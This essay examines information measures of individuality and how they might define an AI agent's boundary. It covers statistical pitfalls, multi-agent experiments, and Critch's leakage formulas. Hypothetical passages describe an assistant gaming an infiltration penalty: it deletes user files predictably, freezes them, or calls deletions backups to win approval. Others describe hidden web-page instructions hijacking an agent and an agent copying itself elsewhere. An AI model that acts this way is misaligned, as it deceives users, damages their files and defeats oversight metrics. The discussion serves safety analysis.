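Most of these methods assume independent observations from a distribution that doesn't change. Living things grow, age and learn, so recordings of them usually violate both assumptions.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time in the first half of a study and 10% in the second. The tosses within each half are independent, but estimating A* from the whole record gives 0.32 bits, because the result of one toss indicates which half it probably came from, and therefore how the next toss will probably land. Rajpal and colleagues could avoid this problem by comparing many runs of their simulation, but a biologist studying one ant colony can't rerun it from the start.

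Unmeasured variables can also make a system seem to predict itself. The lamp that copies a slowly changing lamp has an A of 0, but only if you record the other lamp perfectly. If your sensor misreads the other lamp 10% of the time, A rises to 0.21 bits, because the copying lamp's own state helps you correct the sensor's errors. If you don't record the other lamp at all, A is 0.53 bits. Measuring the environment poorly therefore makes the system look more individual, and collecting more data won't fix this.

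### Testing against shuffled data

In a *surrogate test*, a researcher repeatedly shuffles the data to destroy the relationship in question, recomputes the score each time, and checks whether the real score is unusually high compared with the shuffled scores. The shuffled data have roughly the same estimation bias as the real data, so bias alone is unlikely to make the real score stand out.

However, the shuffling has to preserve everything except the relationship being tested. Suppose two unrelated lamps each have a 1% chance per minute of switching between on and off. Each stays on or off for long stretches, and these often overlap by chance. After 10,000 minutes, the average error in their estimated mutual information is about 50 times what the formula gives for independent observations. Shuffling individual minutes breaks up the long stretches, and more than three-quarters of such pairs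 then pass a test that only 5% of unrelated pairs should pass. Shifting one lamp's whole record in time by a large random amount avoids most of this problem, because it keeps the stretches but breaks their alignment.

The *Tetrahymena* study may have this problem. Swimming speeds change gradually, and if permuting the siblings' data broke up these gradual changes, the thresholds for a significant relationship were probably too low. Fifty permutations are also too few for strict tests on many cells, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1 in 51, or about 0.02. A Bonferroni correction for the 98 cells in the middle phase, which divides the usual 0.05 by the number of tests, would require p-values of about 0.0005. Reaching that level would take nearly 2,000 permutations per cell.

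Shuffling the system's own record is usually too easy a test for A*. It only checks whether the present predicts the future at all, so a drifting boat would pass.

### Choosing the best of many boundaries

Ten variables can be divided into system and environment in 1,022 ways. If a researcher tests every division at the 5% significance level, about 51 will appear significant even if there is no real effect.

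The highest score is also likely to be an overestimate. Suppose you toss 100 unrelated fair coins 100 times each and estimate A* for every coin. The true value is always zero, because the tosses are unpredictable. The average estimate is 0.007 bits, but the highest is typically about 0.05, so reporting only the highest would make the error about seven times as large.

A Bonferroni correction is possible, but it is stricter than necessary when the candidates share variables. It is better to repeat the whole search on each surrogate data set and compare the best real score with the best surrogate scores. This accounts for the number of candidates and their different sizes, but it multiplies the computation for a search that already requires a lot of it.

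### A protocol for a careful study

A study that compares ants with colonies, or any other candidates, could guard against most of these errors as follows:

1. Choose the variables, the candidates and several time steps before computing any scores, and report the results for every time step.
2. Set aside whole colonies or runs as held-out data. Use the others to find the boundary, then score only the chosen candidate on the held-out ones. Setting aside random minutes from the same recording isn't enough, because neighbouring minutes resemble each other.
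3. Build null candidates of the same size from parts that can't interact, such as six ants of the same age from six different colonies. Decide in advance which difference would count as evidence. The excess of the whole over its parts is a better choice than a higher A*, but the study must also decide whether to calculate it from A or A*.
4. Use at least two estimators with different weaknesses, and try each on simulated data with known scores and about the same number of variables and observations.
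5. Recompute each score on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend extrapolating to unlimited data if the estimates change in a straight line as the fractions shrink. If they don't, the study should report that it couldn't estimate the score.

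## Could the measures define the boundary of an AI system?

Anyone who writes rules for an AI system has to say what the system is. Suppose a company promises that its AI agent, a language model that acts on a computer as well as answering questions, will never copy itself to another machine. "Itself" could mean several things:

- the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds;
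- a running instance, which is one copy of the model working on one conversation;
- an instance together with its tools and the files it uses as memory;
- a group of instances that work together.

An agent that emails its notes to another server has broken the promise if the notes are part of the system, but not if the system is only the weights. The company may also want to specify what the agent must leave alone, such as its users' private files. If anyone could compute these boundaries from data, the rules would depend less on how people use words.

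A computed boundary might also reveal agents that nobody has labelled, so Zarncke tries to find agents in raw data. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, he argues that missing an agent is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. He gives language models as a hard case, because one model can be powerful even though it runs on many computers and depends on human operators.

### Weights, transcripts and log files

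The scores for single agents below come from applying the definitions to simple cases, not from published measurements.

The weights usually stay the same while a model is in use, so in a study of one model their entropy is zero. A*, A and nC are then zero too, as for the two-headed coin. If a study covers eight models equally often, the weights have an A* of 3 bits, because they identify which model is running and the same model will still be running a moment later. Neither number depends on what the weights do, so eight files of random numbers would also score 3 bits.

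Most of what changes in a running instance is its transcript, the text of the conversation so far, including the model's own replies and the results from its tools. The transcript normally only grows. Let N be the text that the next step adds, so that S′ consists of S followed by N. If the observer knows how much text each step adds, the next transcript reveals the present one completely:

A* = I(S,N; S) = H(S) − H(S|S,N) = H(S).

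This is the highest value possible, since the present can't carry more information than its own entropy. But the result no longer includes N. A* would be the same whether the model wrote careful plans or random letters. A file that records coin tosses also reaches the maximum, with 100 bits after 100 tosses and 1,000 bits after 1,000.

Agents that work for a long time often replace old text with a summary. A* then falls below H(S), so an agent scores lower for discarding text it doesn't need.

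The other scores don't distinguish the agent from the log file either. The values of Â in the table assume that someone sets the weights to those of one of eight models, using each model equally often, or sets 100 bits of text to each possible string equally often.

| Candidate | A* | A if nothing outside reveals the state | A if there is an exact copy outside | Â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights, in a study of one model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
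| weights, in a study of eight models | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| an agent's transcript of 100 bits | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| a log of 100 coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The measure A drops to zero as soon as someone saves a backup, although this has no effect on the agent. The backup doesn't change Â, but a file's contents normally persist to the next step whether or not an agent uses the file.

One could count only the new text by computing I(N;S), the information the transcript provides about the words that come next. This works better because it is zero for the coin tosses and positive for most language models. But repetition also increases it. An agent that picks one of eight words at random and repeats it forever scores 3 bits at every step.

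### Copies of one model

A company can run thousands of instances of the same model. Two instances that get the same prompt and choose their words without randomness write the same text. Each has an A of 0 if the other counts as part of its environment, although an intervention would show that they are separate, as with Doubrovinski's exact copies.

When instances have different conversations, as most do, the result depends on the ensemble of instances studied. Suppose that eight models each have a different favourite colour and always name it when asked. In a study of all eight, one instance's answer gives 3 bits of information about the answer of another instance of the same model. In a study of only one model, every instance says "green", so the answers share no information. Copies of a model therefore look related only if the study includes other models.

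It can be useful to count copies of a model as one system or as several. A fault in the weights affects every instance, so a company that needs to withdraw a faulty model should treat the instances as one system. But if one instance has read a malicious message, it may be the only one compromised, so a company trying to limit the damage should count the instances separately.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022), a LessWrong post, discusses a more radical version of the first view. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every process that runs the same function. Critch says such an agent draws its boundary around all those processes and regards them as itself. He thinks this only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to say which algorithms count as the same.

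### Memory that the agent keeps elsewhere

Many agents start each session with an empty transcript and read notes they left in an earlier one. Like Bourrat's forgetful woman, such an agent has an A of 0 if we count the notes as part of the environment. If we count them as part of the system, they persist like any other file and raise A* whether or not the agent reads them. Neither score shows whether the notes are part of the agent.

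Experiments can show whether the agent uses them. Such experiments are much easier with software than with living things, because a researcher can save an agent's complete state, change one sentence, and run both versions repeatedly from the same point, which nobody can do with an ant colony.

Suppose an agent plans either to finish a task alone or to ask for help. A researcher writes each plan into the saved state, runs the agent 1,000 times from each version, and records its plan an hour later. If the agent keeps its plan 90% of the time, Â is 0.53 bits. If a separate program assigns the plans and ignores the previous plan, Â is 0, as for the lamp that only copied another lamp. With 2,000 independent runs, the average error from counting is less than 0.001 bits.

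This works only for the parts the researcher can reset. An agent that browses the web also depends on websites, users and other companies' agents, none of which are reset with it. Zarncke mentions the further difficulty that an agent may learn and change its behaviour after the recording ends, perhaps in response to the search itself.

### Groups of language-model agents

Testing one agent may not predict what many will do together. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction between language models can magnify their biases, create new ones, or reverse their individual preferences. These effects change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. The findings are a good reason to test the group as well as its members, but they do not establish which agents belong to the group.

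The most relevant measurements are in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which examines when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. The agents play a game in which each guesses a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. If they all react to the feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to find different roles without talking to one another.

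Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment he used 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions:

- plain instructions;
- a persona for each agent, with details such as a name, an occupation and personality traits;
- a persona plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

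His "practical criterion" summarizes the group by its error V, the difference between the total and the target. If X_k is the guess of agent k, measured from an equal share of the target, the score is

I(V′;V) − Σ I(V′;X_k).

The first part is A* for the one-number summary, and the second adds up how much information each agent's guess alone gives about the group's next error. Like the rule that joined the parity pair, this score compares a whole with its parts, but here every term predicts the group's future. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the amounts from the single guesses. Information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times, so a well-coordinated group can get a negative score.

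Only about 3.5% of the groups had a score that was significant at the 5% level on its own, fewer than the 5% expected if there were no effect. But when Riedl combined the groups' p-values, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶ in each condition. The two results are compatible. If all 200 groups in a condition had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant on its own, but the combined p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶. Pooling can therefore detect a weak effect, but it can also add up a small error in the test that every group shares.

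Riedl supports the pooled result with several other estimators and baselines, so some weak effect seems likely. But the result is about hundreds of groups, and an inspector with a recording of only one would usually learn nothing from this criterion.

Which groups count as most unified also depends on the measure. After a correction for estimation bias, the practical criterion was clearly above zero for groups with plain instructions (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) but only just significant for groups whose agents were thinking about one another (p = 0.02). Riedl nevertheless considers the second kind of group the most integrated, mainly because of a measure of how much information any three agents together give about the group's next error. That measure was clearly positive for these groups (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) and indistinguishable from zero in the other two conditions.

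Even there, three agents together provided little more information than the best two of them. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning with the feedback they all receive. This makes them a little like thermometers in one room, except that the agents' guesses also determine the next feedback. Overall success didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor shared information on its own predicted success, but groups with both did better.

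Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three of them showed similar evidence of synergy and succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting. He warns that all the results come from a single task and that the short recordings limit some of the measures to pairs of agents.

In all these experiments, Riedl decided which ten agents formed a group before he calculated anything, so he tested whether the group was coordinated, not which agents belonged to it. His game could also be used to test whether a measure can find a boundary. Someone could run two groups of ten with different targets, mix their records, remove the labels, and use the measure to search for the correct division. There are 92,378 ways to divide twenty agents into two groups of ten, so a measure that regularly identified the right one would have located a boundary.

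### How alike agents become different

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) studied individuality in another sense in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They placed ten Llama 2 agents at random on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents started with no personalities or memories and differed only in name and position. At each step, an agent sent a message to any agents within five squares, updated a written summary of its situation, and chose where to move.

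The agents took the Myers–Briggs personality test, which uses 93 questions to sort people into 16 types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, but after 100 steps there were five types among them. When agents met, their messages grew similar, but their private summaries remained distinct. Invented details, such as caves and treasure that were not on the grid, also spread between agents.

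Takata and colleagues conclude that individuality can emerge from interaction, but agents 3 and 7, which seem to have had little or no contact with the others, also changed type. The model generates text partly at random, so even isolated agents could become different. The program also gave every agent its own memory from the first step, so the simulation shows how ten predefined agents become different, but not how to find ten agents in a mass of data.

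Computing NTIC would make this work more relevant to the boundary question. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi suggest computing it for networks of language-model agents, because researchers can read each agent's history and the shared context directly. They expect that such networks might show negative values, which occur when synergy dominates. They couldn't establish negative values in swimming cells.

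*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports preregistered tests of two quantitative predictions about small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. One prediction concerns how information limits the growth of wealth. Such a limit could help predict what a group achieves, but it doesn't determine where one agent ends and another begins.

### Measuring leaks across a boundary

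Critch wants to define boundaries mainly to say what AI should respect. His examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border, and he hopes AI will respect the boundary of humanity as a whole. He also thinks a good definition would help with eight problems in AI safety, including confining an AI to a secure "box", building one that accepts correction, and penalizing harmful side effects.

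He divides the world into the environment E and three parts of the system:

- the inside, V, which he calls the viscera;
- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls, such as the senses;
- the active boundary, O, which the inside mainly controls, such as the muscles.

Information should enter only through P and leave only through O. Critch measures leaks in the two directions as

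infiltration = I(V′,O′; E | V,O,P)

exfiltration = I(E′,P′; V | E,O,P)

and then combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. In a perfect boundary both are zero.

Infiltration is closely related to nC. If the system S consists of V, O and P together, the chain rule gives

nC = infiltration + I(P′;E | V,O,P,V′,O′).

The extra term is the information the environment adds about the system's next inputs. So nC, unlike infiltration, counts ordinary perception as a lack of closure. Suppose a user sends an agent one of eight equally likely messages every minute. Each message arrives in an input buffer, and the agent copies it into memory a minute later. Then nC is 3 bits and infiltration is 0. If someone outside also overwrites one bit of the agent's memory with the result of a coin toss every minute, infiltration rises to 1 bit and nC to 4.

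This is a clear improvement for an AI agent, since an agent that never took in anything new would be useless. But the result still depends on the time step. If you observe only every two minutes, a message has already passed through the buffer into memory by the next observation, so infiltration is 3 bits even without the coin toss.

Critch's definition of a living system requires low leakage, and it also requires the inside and the boundary to carry out a decision-making process that maintains this arrangement. He describes this process with a rule that predicts the system's next inside state and actions from its present state, without using information about the environment. If such a rule predicts the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero.

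In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant agrees with most of this but doubts that every part of a boundary is either active or passive, since both sides may control a part, or neither may. Critch answers that you can work out how much each side controls each feature and assign it to the side that controls it more. Garrabrant isn't satisfied, and a document that a user and an agent edit together shows why. You can assign the document to whichever of them makes more of the changes, but a few more edits by the other would turn an input into an output.

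### A boundary that nobody has tested

A low leakage score may only mean that nothing has tried to get in. Suppose an agent's memory file has no password, but nobody outside writes to it during a month of recording. Its infiltration is then zero, as it would be if the file were locked. The formula averages over possible histories, so someone could include histories in which attackers try to change the file, but they would have to decide which attacks to include and how often they happen. An attack precise enough to get through any defence would also make every boundary look leaky.

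An experimenter can avoid some of this difficulty by writing to the file and checking whether the agent changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) had already used interventions to identify agents, which it defines roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, suppose a program sorts email by pressing "keep" or "delete", and an experimenter swaps what the two buttons do. The program counts as an agent only if it starts pressing the other button, which would show that it was choosing buttons for their effects.

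When a program would change only after retraining, it is unclear whether the agent is the program or the training process that produced it. The method also needs a list of variables to start from, and as Abel and colleagues objected in 2025, whether a causal model contains an agent depends on that list. The method can show that something chooses between "keep" and "delete", but not whether that something includes the agent's notes or tools.

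Zarncke compares intervention to how people check whether something is an agent, by prodding it to see if it evades. He considers intervention promising but left it out of his own program, which at the end of 2025 couldn't yet find agents in real-world data.

### Training an AI to keep its score low

Suppose a company trains an assistant with a penalty for infiltration into a user's private files. The files are the inside, and the user's approvals are the passive boundary, so any change to the files should go through an approval. Several kinds of bad behaviour would still get a low penalty.

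The assistant could avoid the penalty on infiltration by interfering predictably. If it secretly deletes the user's new files on half of all days, chosen at random, infiltration is 1 bit a day. If it deletes them every day, it does more damage, but infiltration is 0 because its behaviour no longer varies and so carries no information.

It could also freeze the files. Files with only one possible state can't take in any information, so this would meet the condition on leakage. But it would not meet Critch's further requirement that the system keep making decisions, so a penalty on leakage alone leaves out an important part of his definition.

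Interference can also be hard to detect. The company would have to estimate infiltration from data, and an estimator that measures one change at a time could miss influence that appears only in a combination of changes, as in the parity pair. An assistant trained against the estimator for long enough might learn to produce such combinations because they get a lower penalty.

Interventions would solve the first of these problems. The company could run the assistant with its deletions switched on and off, and the effect on the files would be obvious however regular the deletions were. Interventions wouldn't help if the assistant gets files deleted by misleading the user. If the assistant describes a deletion as a backup and the user approves it, everything has passed through the proper channel, so infiltration is zero.

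### Which crossings do harm?

Critch argues that a boundary can be crossed without being violated. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex opens first, in a way that leaves Bailey's decision-making intact, and Bailey then opens too. The exchange crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it, because it follows Bailey's own decision rule.

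This distinction is sensible, and it means that the size of a leak doesn't measure harm. An engineer who repairs an agent's corrupted memory causes a large infiltration but helps the agent's users. A web page with hidden instructions can take control of the agent without any infiltration, because the agent reads web pages through its normal inputs. If the agent keeps web pages in its memory file, what counts as an infiltration can depend on where someone drew the boundary. A malicious line in that file is an infiltration if the file belongs to the inside, and ordinary perception if it belongs to the passive boundary.

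The decision rule doesn't settle these cases either. An agent that obeys hidden instructions is still following its own rule, even if that rule makes it easy to deceive. The same is true of someone who hands over their savings to a con artist. To count these cases as violations, the definition would have to distinguish informed agreement from agreement based on a lie.

Critch still sees boundaries as a promising basis for cooperation. He argues that people and AI systems could more easily agree to respect boundaries than to share one another's preferences, because anyone can describe a boundary in terms of information and causation. He calls this speculation but suspects there is a theorem behind it. One commenter on his post worries that people will come to treat boundaries as valuable in themselves and end up lonely. The commenter also asks how the theory would handle a baby, who acquires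 boundaries over many years. Parents have to override an infant's decisions all the time, so a rule against crossing boundaries would need to define when this is allowed.
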